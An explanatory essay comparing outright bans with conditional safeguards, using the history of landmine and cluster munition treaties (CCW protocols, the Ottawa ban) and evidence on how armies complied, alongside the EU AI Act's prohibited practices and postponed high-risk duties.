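# Banning an AI use or permitting it under safeguards: evidence from mines, cluster munitions and AI

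## What a ban and a conditional safeguard are

A government that wants to protect people from a dangerous technology can ban the technology or some use of it, or it can permit the technology on condition that users take certain precautions. A law on landmines, for example, may forbid an army to lay a minefield, or it may allow the minefield if the army fences it, maps it and clears it afterwards. States have tried both approaches with landmines and cluster munitions. Legislators now face the same choice over uses of artificial intelligence, including facial recognition by the police and software that produces sexual images of real people.

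A categorical ban forbids a thing or a use whatever precautions anyone takes. For example, members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty undertake "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines (quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Mines*). An army that offers to fence its minefield gets no exemption. A conditional safeguard permits a thing or a use as long as somebody follows stated procedures or meets stated technical requirements.

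A categorical ban can be narrow. Laura Bruun, who studies autonomous weapons at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that past arms treaties had prohibited four kinds of things: functions, effects, ways of using a weapon, and weapons with certain physical features. A rule against aiming mines at civilians is therefore categorical, even though it leaves the mines themselves legal.

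A conditional safeguard is attractive because it preserves the technology's benefits. Mines slow an advancing enemy, and an army that may lay them only if they are fenced off keeps that advantage. But the safety of people living nearby then depends on someone building the fence.

### Who has to act

The deployer is the person or body that puts a system to use, such as an army, a police force or a company, and is often not its maker. The word comes from European Union law on AI. The legal definition, which the German engineering association VDE quotes, covers any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private, non-professional use. The word also fits an army with a stock of mines.

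Some safeguards are conditions on use, which the deployer must meet each time. For example, soldiers mark the edge of a minefield, or a police officer checks a match proposed by a facial recognition system before arresting anyone. Others are conditions on design, which the maker builds in, such as a fuse that destroys the mine after a set period or a filter that stops an image generator from producing certain pictures.

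A condition on design requires the maker to act once, in a factory or a laboratory, usually with time to test the result, and every unit then carries the safeguard. This can still fail, because the maker may skimp, the mechanism may work less well in mud than on a test range, and the deployer may buy a model without the safeguard or, with software, remove it. A condition on use requires much more of the deployer, who has to act on every occasion, perhaps under fire or short of staff. The person the safeguard protects, such as a farmer or a suspect, usually has no way of knowing whether anyone carried it out.

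The compliance rate is the share of uses in which the responsible person carries out the required safeguard. It strongly affects how much harm the safeguard prevents. Suppose that armies fence 60 per cent of their minefields, and that a fence prevents 90 per cent of the civilian casualties a minefield would otherwise cause. If all the minefields are about equally dangerous, the fencing rule prevents 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, of the casualties. Better fences would add little, because most of the remaining harm comes from the unfenced minefields.

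The same arithmetic applies to a ban, since armies can ignore a ban too. The safeguard prevents a share *c* × *e* of the harm, where *c* is the compliance rate and *e* is the share of harm that the safeguard prevents when someone carries it out. A ban prevents more harm than the safeguard if *b*, the share by which it reduces use, is greater than *c* × *e*. In the example, a ban that cut mine-laying by half would do slightly worse than the fencing rule, and one that cut it by three quarters would do a good deal better. This comparison leaves out the benefits that users lose under a ban. It also assumes that deployers who skip the safeguard are no more dangerous than the rest, which is doubtful, since an army too hurried to put up a fence may also be too hurried to choose carefully where it lays mines.

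### Mines, cluster munitions and duds

A mine is a munition that lies under, on or near the ground and explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. An anti-personnel mine is the kind that a person sets off. The 1996 rules, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), define anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The Mine Ban Treaty drops "primarily", which leaves a government less room to argue that a mine was mainly meant for something else. Neither definition includes mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

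A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters many small explosive submunitions over an area. Each submunition is meant to explode when it lands. One that fails to do so and stays on the ground is a dud, and the dud rate, or failure rate, is the share of submunitions that become duds. Even a low rate can leave many duds behind. For example, a strike that scatters 600 submunitions with a dud rate of 5 per cent leaves 30 duds.

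Both weapons go on harming civilians after the fighting ends because the victim, rather than a soldier, sets off a mine or an unstable dud. This can happen when someone steps on it, ploughs it up or, in the case of a child, picks it up to see what it is, and a ceasefire does not disarm it. Civilians are the main victims of mines and suffer the consequences for years or even decades after peace returns, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. The guide's older cost estimates help to explain why the harm lasts so long. A mine costs $3 to $30 on average, while removing one costs $300 to $1,000.

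The two weapons cause this harm in different ways, so people have proposed different safeguards for them. A mine that kills a farmer ten years later has worked as its maker intended, so a rule can require the army to fence the ground or the maker to limit the mine's life. A dud submunition has malfunctioned, so the obvious condition on design is greater reliability, while conditions on use mostly concern where an army may fire the weapon.

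### One convention with both kinds of rule

States first set out detailed rules for mines in the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which contains both categorical bans and conditional safeguards. It consists of a general framework and a set of protocols, each on its own subject. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may leave the rest. The UN's treaty record, listed under the full title *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, shows 128 parties. Not all of them have accepted the current rules on mines, which are in the amended Protocol II. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Convention had 126 parties in July 2023, of which 119 had accepted Protocol I and 106 the amended Protocol II.

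Protocol I, a single sentence, bans any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. No precaution makes such a weapon lawful. Natalie Nunn, a specialist in the law of war, writes in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that the drafters targeted one harmful property of fragments rather than fragmentation weapons in general, which gave engineers a standard they could understand and test. Canada and Israel still put on record their understanding that the ban does not cover plastic in detonators or other parts not designed to injure.

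Protocol II instead permits mines under conditions, which states tightened in 1996 in what is now Amended Protocol II. Its central provision for mines that soldiers lay by hand lets the army choose between the two sorts of condition. Either the mines must destroy or deactivate themselves, or the army must mark, monitor, fence and eventually clear the area. The protocol also contains a few categorical bans, including one on anti-personnel mines that metal detectors cannot find. Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and Protocol V covers clearing unexploded and abandoned munitions.

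States make these rules by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes a review conference that year at which a few countries blocked progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons. Consensus is more a habit than a legal requirement. The Convention says that states must adopt new protocols in the same way as the Convention itself, which delegates adopted without a vote in 1980 after failing to agree on how to vote. According to *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, the UN's legal office advised in 1995 that later conferences were free to choose another procedure. They have still kept to consensus. The states that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions altogether had to negotiate their treaties elsewhere.

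The 1980 text also had no procedure for checking compliance. West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to verify alleged violations, but the negotiators could not agree on it. France and Italy recorded their regret. When China signed, it complained that the lack of supervision or verification weakened the Convention's binding force. This gap is more serious for a conditional safeguard than for a categorical ban, because whether a minefield is lawful depends on what the soldiers did around it. An outsider who learns only that an army has used mines cannot tell whether it broke the rule.

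### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a similar mixture. Article 5 bans a list of practices, and a larger part of the law permits "high-risk" uses subject to duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the eight entries on the original list, which include harmful manipulation, social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition. The Forum stresses that the Act bans practices rather than technologies, so the same system may be legal for one purpose and illegal for another. Breaching a ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

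High-risk uses, such as credit scoring or AI in medical devices, are those that legislators thought dangerous enough to need controls but useful enough to allow. The Act divides responsibility for them between the deployer and the provider, which is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider's duties are largely conditions on design. It must manage risks, use training data of adequate quality, document the system and have its conformity with the rules assessed before sale. The deployer's duties are conditions on use, which the European Commission's *Article 26* lists in full. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system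 presents a risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but legislators postponed them that summer through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The reason they gave was that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has these dates:

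| Applies from | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans; a duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
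| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products in Annex I |

A high-risk system already on the market when these duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

In December 2026, all ten bans apply, while the main body of conditional safeguards will not apply for at least another year. These dates don't show how well the bans work. In early 2026, a year after the first eight took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

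Bans and conditional safeguards also overlap. Most systems that fall under an exception to an Article 5 ban count as high-risk, so they must meet a set of conditions instead. One of the new bans on sexual images applies to the provider of an ordinary image generator only if the provider has failed to build in adequate safeguards, so for that provider the ban works as a condition on design.

### Two questions for every case

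The text of a rule is a poor guide to whether deployers carried out its conditions, or whether a ban, where one existed, did better. For both the mine rules and the AI duties, the answers depend on what people did once the rule was in force.

Protocol I and the ban on blinding lasers look like successes. Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, credits early and precise drafting, before armies had come to rely on the weapons. Bruun argues that the CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest. If she is right, compliance with those bans is weak evidence for bans in general, since armies gave up very little. Mines and cluster munitions are a harder test because armies had them in stock and wanted to use them.

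## Rules for laying anti-personnel mines, and how armies followed them

Armies laid mines on a huge scale in the Second World War, but international law barely regulated them for decades afterwards. The Hague conventions of 1907 regulated mines at sea but did not mention mines on land. Burris Carnahan writes in *The Law of Land Mine Warfare* that governments became interested in the subject in the 1970s because terrorists were using booby traps and time bombs, and armies were acquiring remotely delivered mines, which an aircraft, rocket or gun scatters from a distance. Carnahan, a US Air Force lawyer, was in the American delegation at the Geneva conference of 1979 and 1980, where a working group turned a British draft into Protocol II.

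He distinguishes two ways mines threaten civilians. Soldiers may lay them where civilians live or travel, and the mines may stay there for years after the army no longer needs them. The negotiators wrote rules for both.

### What Protocol II required in 1980

The ICRC's text of the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980) forbids armies to aim mines at civilians or to place them indiscriminately, such as where there is no military objective. Most of the other rules set conditions on use, and many leave commanders considerable discretion. For example, armies must take "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians, but the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, so a commander in difficulty could argue that very little is feasible.

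In a town or village where ground forces were neither fighting nor about to fight, soldiers could lay mines by hand only if they placed them on or near an enemy military objective or took steps to protect civilians. The Protocol gives warning signs, sentries and fences as examples of such steps, but it contains no general duty to mark or fence a minefield.

The rules on records were firmer. Each side had to record the location of all its "pre-planned" minefields, a term the Protocol does not define, and "endeavour" to record the others. Once the fighting stopped, both sides had to use their records to protect civilians. They also had to exchange the records as soon as neither side's forces remained on the other's territory. The parties had to try to reach an agreement about clearance, but they did not have to clear any mines.

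The Protocol allowed an army to scatter remotely delivered mines only in an area that was, or contained, a military objective. The army also had to either be able to record their location accurately or fit every mine with an effective neutralising mechanism, such as a self-destruct fuse. It had to warn civilians in advance, "unless circumstances do not permit".

The Protocol did not apply to civil wars, where most mine use took place. It permitted mines that metal detectors cannot find and did not regulate exports. Neither the Protocol nor the Convention had a procedure for checking compliance. Only 57 states had joined the Convention by the end of 1995, compared with 186 that had ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

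### The Red Cross study of 1996

When states met in 1995 to strengthen these rules, many defence ministries wanted to keep their mines. At an ICRC meeting in 1994, military experts had agreed unanimously that their own forces used mines responsibly, and had blamed irregular fighters for most of the harm. Nobody had published a study testing these claims against the history of past wars, so the ICRC commissioned one.

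The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) was written mainly by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had just spent three years as the UN's senior adviser on mine clearance. The military historian Geoffrey Best helped him by searching the major military libraries, and officials from a dozen countries answered questions. In February 1996 a group of serving and retired officers from eight countries discussed the draft, added material and agreed unanimously on the conclusions. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed those conclusions.

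Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found few in which mine use was consistent with international law or with the army's own doctrine, if it had one. NATO's standard, for example, required its armies to fence, mark, record and map every minefield, but they sometimes departed from it when they fought guerrillas. Blagden thought disciplined armies tended to copy an opponent who laid mines carelessly.

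The table gives ten of the cases. Blagden names two of the countries in it, Croatia and Bosnia-Herzegovina, as parties to the Protocol.

| Conflict | Marked or fenced? | Mapped? | Cleared afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Libya, 1942 | Many of the larger minefields, but most markings have gone | Yes, but any surviving maps are out of date | Partly, during oil exploration in Libya |
| Korea, 1951–53 | Some, but shelling and rain damaged the fences | Yes, not always accurately | No record of large-scale help from the armies that fought there |
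| India–Pakistan, 1947–71 | Not stated | Yes, and both sides handed over maps | Yes, soon after each war |
| Rhodesia, 1963 and 1974–80 | Yes, but residents later took the fences and signs | Not stated | About 10 per cent by the mid-1990s |
| Mozambique, 1976–93 | No | No, apart from some maps that one side apparently kept | Partly, under UN programmes |
| Cambodia, from 1978 | No | No | Partly, but fighters re-mined some cleared land |
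| Afghanistan, from 1979 | Rarely | Some Soviet maps, mostly too inaccurate for clearance | Partly, by aid organisations |
| Falkland Islands, 1982 (Argentine mines) | Often not | Often not | Abandoned after injuries to the clearance team |
| Croatia, 1991–95 (party) | No significant marking reported | Poor and incomplete in 1993, some better maps later | Some attempted |
| Bosnia-Herzegovina, 1992–95 (party) | Few adequately | Some | Some attempted, with heavy losses among the deminers |

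Blagden also doubted that the mines had much military value. He found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. In 1991 Iraq defended Kuwait with an estimated nine million mines of all kinds, but an American division broke through the Iraqi positions in two hours, having expected to need 18. He concluded that mines succeeded completely only against civilians, as when the Iraqi government used them to stop Kurdish villagers from farming. The US Army disagreed and maintained that mines saved its soldiers' lives. If Blagden was right, the conditional rules were preserving a fairly small military benefit.

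Readers have good reasons to treat this study with caution. The ICRC commissioned it after coming out in favour of a ban in February 1994. Blagden had no access to classified material, and much of his evidence on recent wars comes from his own visits. Best found that military historians had hardly written about mines, so some armies may have kept proper records that never reached a public library. The study also can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because Blagden did not count how many minefields each army had marked, and one of his 26 cases is the Philippines, whose government did not let its forces use anti-personnel mines.

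The study is weaker still as a test of Protocol II. Fifteen of the conflicts began before 1980, seven of those had ended by then, and many of the later ones were civil wars. Blagden writes as though the Protocol required conspicuous marking everywhere, which it did not. In Croatia, for example, leaving a minefield unfenced did not necessarily violate the Protocol, but having no map of a pre-planned minefield would have, to the extent that the fighting counted as a war between states.

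The record from before 1980 is much better evidence on whether soldiers can carry out the procedures at all. Armies had long ordered their men to mark and map minefields, mainly to protect their own troops, which is a stronger motive than most treaties provide. Soldiers still often failed to do it. In Korea, five Australian soldiers became casualties when they walked into a minefield that their Canadian allies had laid around an outpost without marking or recording it.

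### Why the procedures failed

Problems with mapping began while soldiers were laying the mines. Professional engineers could map a minefield reasonably well if they had planned it in advance. Under fire they mostly did not make maps, according to the ICRC study, and mapping in hills or forest took skills many units lacked. Some factions in civil wars had soldiers who could not read or write.

Even an accurate minefield map could become wrong, because mines moved after soldiers laid them. In the 1962 war between India and China, mines slid down snowy slopes even though soldiers had anchored them. Around South African bases, some mines moved as much as 30 centimetres through the soil, and heavy rain brought others to the surface, where soldiers saw them floating. Animals also set mines off, so troops regularly had to enter the minefields to remove carcasses and replace mines. They had accidents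 because they took short cuts and the mines were no longer where they expected.

Fences needed constant repair too, and the repairs usually stopped when the army withdrew. In poor countries, villagers took the posts and wire for houses and livestock pens. They used small metal signs to reinforce corners and large plastic ones as roof tiles. Painted stones lasted longest because nobody had another use for them. Villagers who took a fence often knew where the mines were, but refugees who returned later did not.

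Accurate minefield maps became outdated when other forces laid more mines. In Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola, positions changed hands repeatedly, and the new occupants would add to the existing minefield or lay another one outside it. Armies also withheld their maps after a ceasefire, because they feared that the fighting would start again and the enemy would benefit from the maps. In Mozambique, the governing party, Frelimo, apparently had maps but never gave them to the UN's clearance headquarters.

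These problems compound. Suppose a farmer is safe only if the army maps the minefield correctly, the mines stay in place, the fence stays up, nobody adds more mines, and the army hands over its map. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of happening, all five happen only about a third of the time.

Later research supports the point about fences. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) studied ten mine-affected countries and territories in 2006. *A Guide to Marking and Fencing in Mine Action Programmes* (GICHD, 2008) describes signs and fences that people quickly stole, and others that they ignored because they needed the land. Blagden is among those thanked in the guide, so it is not a fully independent check. But GICHD was more hopeful than he was, and found that marking can reduce risk cheaply when a programme gives it dedicated staff and a budget and involves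 local people.

Croatia is the clearest example. Hardly anyone marked minefields there during the war, but by the end of 2006 a national mine action centre had 12,328 warning signs in place. Marking became practicable once a permanent body was responsible for it in peacetime. A lack of funds could still prevent it, as in Afghanistan, where the programme planned to mark 36 square kilometres in 2006–07 and marked none.

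### India and Pakistan

Blagden's main exception is the series of wars that India and Pakistan fought between 1947 and 1971. The wars were short and fairly static, with limited aims. Both armies mapped their minefields carefully, handed over the maps afterwards and removed the mines quickly. Most minefields lay on farmland that both countries valued. Clearance caused a few casualties among engineers, but civilian casualties were reportedly negligible. The mines made only a marginal difference to the wars' outcomes. This account relies heavily on one Indian general, Dipankar Banerjee, who took part in the expert meeting.

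From such cases the ICRC group drew up seven conditions. Armies had used mines in accordance with military doctrine only infrequently, the experts concluded, and only where all of these were true:

1. Both sides had disciplined, professional armies with a high sense of responsibility, and were fighting a short international war.
2. The front was fairly static.
3. Mines were not a major part of the conflict.
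4. The forces had enough time and resources to mark, monitor and maintain their minefields.
5. The mined land was valuable enough, economically or militarily, to ensure that somebody would clear it.
6. The parties could afford to clear it, and did so without delay.
7. Political leaders were willing to limit the use of mines strictly and to clear them.

Some of these conditions nearly restate the result, since armies with the means and the will to maintain and clear their minefields would be expected to do so. The list is more useful for showing how many conditions must be met at once, and the officer who lays the mines controls few of them. Because the experts drew the list from past wars, those wars cannot be used to test it.

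The crisis that followed the attack on India's parliament in December 2001 offers a partial test. India and Pakistan massed troops along their border and mined it. Several of the conditions held, since the same two professional armies faced each other across a static line without going to war, and much of the land was again farmland. The main difference was the number of mines. Governance Now's *Weapons of blind destruction* cites an estimate of about two million from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. According to Dawn's *AI deplores mining of border areas*, Amnesty International complained in June 2002 that neither government had released figures, and said that the armies had evacuated civilians from many of the mined areas.

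The results were much worse than in the earlier wars. The Indian Army suffered 1,776 casualties while laying and removing its mines between December 2001 and April 2005, according to a parliamentary committee cited in the National Herald interview *Operation Parakram saw the largest use of anti-personnel mines by any government*. The same interview cites a 2004 survey by an Indian non-governmental organisation that counted at least 1,295 civilian casualties. Landmine Monitor, the Campaign's regular report, found that the mines had directly affected more than 6,000 families in 21 villages, according to The Friday Times' *Deathtraps along the border*.

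Pakistan seems to have cleared its side fairly quickly. In May 2003 it told the Campaign that it had removed about 99 per cent of its mines along the Indian border, according to Dawn's *Peshawar landmines almost cleared says report*. Nobody outside the government appears to have confirmed this.

These sources don't show how much of the border either army fenced or mapped, so the casualties might reflect broken rules, or rules that offered too little protection even when soldiers followed them. According to Human Rights Watch, Indian military sources blamed faulty equipment. Secrecy made the cause harder to establish. Human Rights Watch found that after newspapers reported deaths from mine explosions, Indian Army officers asked the Punjab government to restrict journalists' movements near the border, and one report suggested that prosecutors might use the Official Secrets Act to suppress information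 about minefields. An army has military reasons to keep the location of its minefields secret, but people living nearby need that information, as does anyone checking whether the army followed the rules.

### The Australian minefield at Dat Do

Blagden wrote that none of the armies in Vietnam, including Australia's, had kept full records of its minefields. Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, objected in a letter to the ICRC in May 1996. He wrote that Australian forces had recorded their minefields and sent the records to all the allied headquarters in Vietnam, and that copies were in the army's archives. According to McLachlan, Australian engineers had cleared the minefields before Australia withdrew, and their commander at the time had confirmed that they fenced and marked the minefields scrupulously. The ICRC printed the letter in the study.

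The minister may well have been right about the records, but the best-known Australian minefield of the war was a disaster for reasons that had little to do with paperwork. Greg Lockhart's *The Minefield* (2007) describes how Brigadier Stuart Graham, who commanded the Australian task force in Phuoc Tuy province, ordered a fenced minefield 11 kilometres long in 1967. It ran through the south of the province, past the town of Dat Do, and was meant to keep the Viet Cong away from the villages. There was a sensible argument for it, since patrols alone would have tied down the whole task force, according to the 5 RAR Association's *5 RAR Republic of South Vietnam 1966*, a history by veterans of one of its battalions.

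Engineers laid more than 20,000 M16 mines, which jump into the air before they explode. They fitted many with an anti-lift device, a grenade underneath meant to go off if anyone picked up the mine. Australian and South Vietnamese troops were supposed to guard the barrier, but the guard was ineffective, according to *A minefield*, a history on the Australian government's Anzac Portal. The Viet Cong got through the fences, lifted the mines and used them against the soldiers who had laid them.

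The guerrillas learned to lift the mines partly by luck. Lockhart writes that one of them lifted a mine whose grenade failed to explode because the detonator was damp, and his comrades studied the mechanism and trained others. Australian records show that mines were already missing by the night of 28–29 May 1967, while engineers were still working on the barrier. Lockhart attributes hundreds of casualties among the Australians and their allies to the stolen mines. Simon Kearney's newspaper report *Blunder that killed 60 troops* (2005) put Australian deaths at 60 or more, including five engineers who died laying the minefield.

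The Australians cleared at least part of the minefield, as the minister said. A photograph from about April 1970 shows a section that armoured vehicles had cleared and ploughed. In its caption, the Australian War Memorial says that mines went on killing and injuring local people for years. Some of those may have been mines that the guerrillas had stolen and planted elsewhere, which no Australian map would have shown. The fence and the map were useful only as long as soldiers also watched the minefield. Protocol II, adopted in 1980, mentioned sentries only as one possible precaution in populated areas.

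### American mines in the 1991 Gulf War

If soldiers cannot be relied on to fence and map minefields, the maker can build a safeguard into the mine instead. The United States had done this with its scatterable mines. A timer destroys each one after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if the timer fails, the battery is designed to run down within 120 days. The 1991 war against Iraq was the largest use of these mines in combat up to that time. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, investigated the results in *Military Operations* (2002).

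American forces used about 118,000 mines, all with self-destruct fuses. Nearly all were Gators, which aircraft drop in canisters that mix anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. The Pentagon gave the auditors no evidence that these mines had killed Iraqi soldiers, destroyed their equipment or blocked their movement. It also attributed no American casualties to American mines, although the cause of many explosions was never established.

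The armed forces kept poor track of where the mines were. A postwar Army report found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that ground units had then driven through Gator minefields they didn't know about. Soldiers left many of the minefields unmarked because they had no quick way to mark them. The United States had not yet joined the Convention in 1991. Even if it had, the Protocol would have let it scatter mines without accurately recording where they were, as long as the mines had an effective fuse and the minefield was not pre-planned.

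The fuse's effectiveness was disputed. The Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99 per cent of the time, which implies about 12 failures among 118,000 mines. CMS, a contractor Kuwait had hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977. Blagden had given a figure of some 1,700 in 1996, but he also got it from CMS, so the auditors' figure of 1,977 does not independently confirm his.

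The Department of Defense (2004) called the contractor's data unreliable and gave a good example. CMS reported finding 746 failed anti-tank mines of one artillery-delivered type, although American forces had fired only 432 of them. GAO could not explain the discrepancy, but replied that the department had offered no figures of its own, and that the department's own manager for mines had visited the clearance work and thought the contractor's recording thorough and accurate.

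Even if the objection is right, the contractor's count contradicts the claim of 99.99 per cent. Excluding every artillery-fired mine leaves 1,046 Gators, of which 841 were anti-personnel mines. American aircraft had dropped 27,535 anti-personnel Gators, so the mines found in this one sector alone imply a failure rate of 3 per cent, assuming that CMS identified them correctly and that the armed forces counted their own mines properly. The Army's 1998 field manual gave a similar figure, warning that 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

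The gap may exist because conditions in war differ from those on a test range. The Pentagon had tested almost 67,000 of these mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none was still live at the end. In combat, a pilot may release a canister at the wrong height or speed, and mines land in soft sand or on rock. Blagden had also argued in the ICRC study that makers calculate a mine's reliability from its components and leave out the people who use it.

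A fuse that works 97 per cent of the time still removes most of the long-term danger, including from mines laid on missions that nobody recorded. It does much less to reduce the cost of clearance. Some of the failed mines may have been harmless because their batteries had died, but the contractor's teams could not tell which, so they treated all of them as dangerous. A farmer who finds one cannot tell either. Blagden thought that a fuse would have to work 99.6 per cent of the time, the standard for humanitarian clearance, before people could safely use the land without a search.

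## The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines

The parties to the CCW tried to improve its rules on mines before anyone negotiated a ban. Their review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, but they could not agree on mines there, so they met twice more in Geneva. On 3 May 1996 they adopted Amended Protocol II, which extends the rules to civil wars and tightens the conditions for using mines.

### Stricter conditions

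Under the amended text, an army that lays ordinary anti-personnel mines by hand must put them inside a marked perimeter, monitored by soldiers, with a fence or something equivalent to keep civilians out. The markings must be durable and visible to anyone about to walk in. Before the army leaves, it must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept these duties. An army is exempt if it cannot comply because an enemy attack has forced it out of the area. This exception covers some of the worst cases, such as the Cambodian minefields that repeatedly changed hands.

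An army need not fence its mines if they destroy themselves. The Protocol's Technical Annex sets the standard for these mines and for all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

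The White House (1997) described this as a combined reliability of 99.9 per cent. The figure is correct, but it includes intact mines with dead batteries as successes, and clearance teams in Kuwait had to treat every such mine as live. The contractor's count there implied a failure rate of about 3 per cent, which would have been well within the 10 per cent limit.

The Annex also defines a detectable mine as one that gives a metal detector a signal at least as strong as 8 grams of iron would. Governments could postpone both standards for mines they had already made, for up to nine years after the Protocol entered into force in December 1998. Until the end of 2007, some armies could therefore go on using old mines that did not fully meet either standard.

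Parties must punish people who wilfully kill or injure civilians in breach of the Protocol, and they meet every year to discuss how it is working, but there are no inspectors. The US delegate told the closing meeting that the United States had wanted a procedure for investigating suspected breaches, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996).

The new conditions had some effect on which mines governments made. Pakistan announced that it had frozen a programme for remotely delivered mines because they would not meet the standard, and had ordered its factories to stop making undetectable mines. Both decisions concerned design, which a government can enforce at the factory.

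### Why many states wanted more

The United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996) shows from the closing speeches that many delegates were unhappy with the text they had just adopted. Switzerland calculated that the technical standards would not fully apply for 11 or 12 years. Mexico complained that the self-destruct requirement would eliminate cheap mines and encourage expensive ones. India, which had wanted to ban scattered mines, pointed out that nobody can map them accurately, whether or not they destroy themselves.

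Several delegates doubted that armies would obey. Belgium argued that without verification and punishment, states could avoid their new obligations whenever they wished. New Zealand said experience with the 1980 rules had shown that states could not be relied on to police themselves. Pakistan observed that indiscriminate mine use had been worst after those rules took effect, because many non-parties ignored them and some parties violated them.

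The ICRC's representative called the limits on use "woefully inadequate". He regretted that a humanitarian treaty had, for the first time, both permitted an indiscriminate weapon and implicitly promoted new models of it. He did not expect the Protocol to reduce civilian casualties much.

Other governments were more satisfied. China said that mines remained an effective means of self-defence for many countries, and that the law had to balance this against humanitarian concerns. The conference's president, Johan Molander of Sweden, personally thought a total ban was the only lasting solution, but he acknowledged that most states probably disagreed. The conference worked by consensus, so a ban had no chance.

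Canada announced at the same meeting that it would keep pressing for stricter rules within the CCW and would also invite governments that favoured a ban to a separate meeting in Ottawa.

### From Ottawa to Oslo

Fifty states took part in the Ottawa meeting of October 1996, and another 24 observed. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998) write that the other delegations had not expected this. Both worked for the ICRC and were in its delegation at the final negotiations. They recall that only about 50 governments publicly supported a ban at the time, and that most people considered Amended Protocol II the strictest agreement possible.

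Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly urged states to conclude a ban as soon as possible, by 157 votes to none with ten abstentions. Officials from more than a hundred governments then discussed the draft in Vienna and Bonn. They disagreed mainly over verification. Some wanted inspections like those in disarmament treaties, while others thought that a clear prohibition mattered more and that elaborate checks might discourage states from joining. The ICRC favoured an independent body to investigate reports of mine use, but asked governments not to delay the ban for it. It argued that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no means of verification.

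In June 1997, 97 of the 156 states attending a conference in Brussels signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September. If consensus failed, the rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never had to call a vote, according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), written that month. But because a vote was possible, Selebi could settle a point by judging where the majority stood, and a single government could no longer block it.

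### The exceptions the United States wanted

The United States decided only in August to negotiate in Oslo as a full participant. The first of its two main requests was to keep using anti-personnel mines in Korea. President Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, only 27 miles from Seoul. The mines would slow an invasion while reinforcements arrived. He said they lay in clearly marked areas in a zone without villages, so they were not causing the humanitarian problem.

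The second request concerned mixed weapons such as the Gator, whose anti-personnel mines are meant to stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank ones. The treaty was going to allow anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when somebody tampers with it, as long as they were part of an anti-vehicle mine, attached to it or underneath it. American negotiators proposed adding the words "or near", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. Their own anti-personnel mines would then have counted as anti-handling devices. One negotiator told Velin that this would only change what the mines were called.

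When the Korean exception failed, the Americans asked instead for nine years to phase out their mines and a right to leave the treaty if attacked. The ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997) records that they obtained a 24-hour suspension of the talks on 16 September. They could not win enough support, however, and the next day they withdrew their proposals and the other delegations agreed on the text. The delegations formally adopted it on 18 September.

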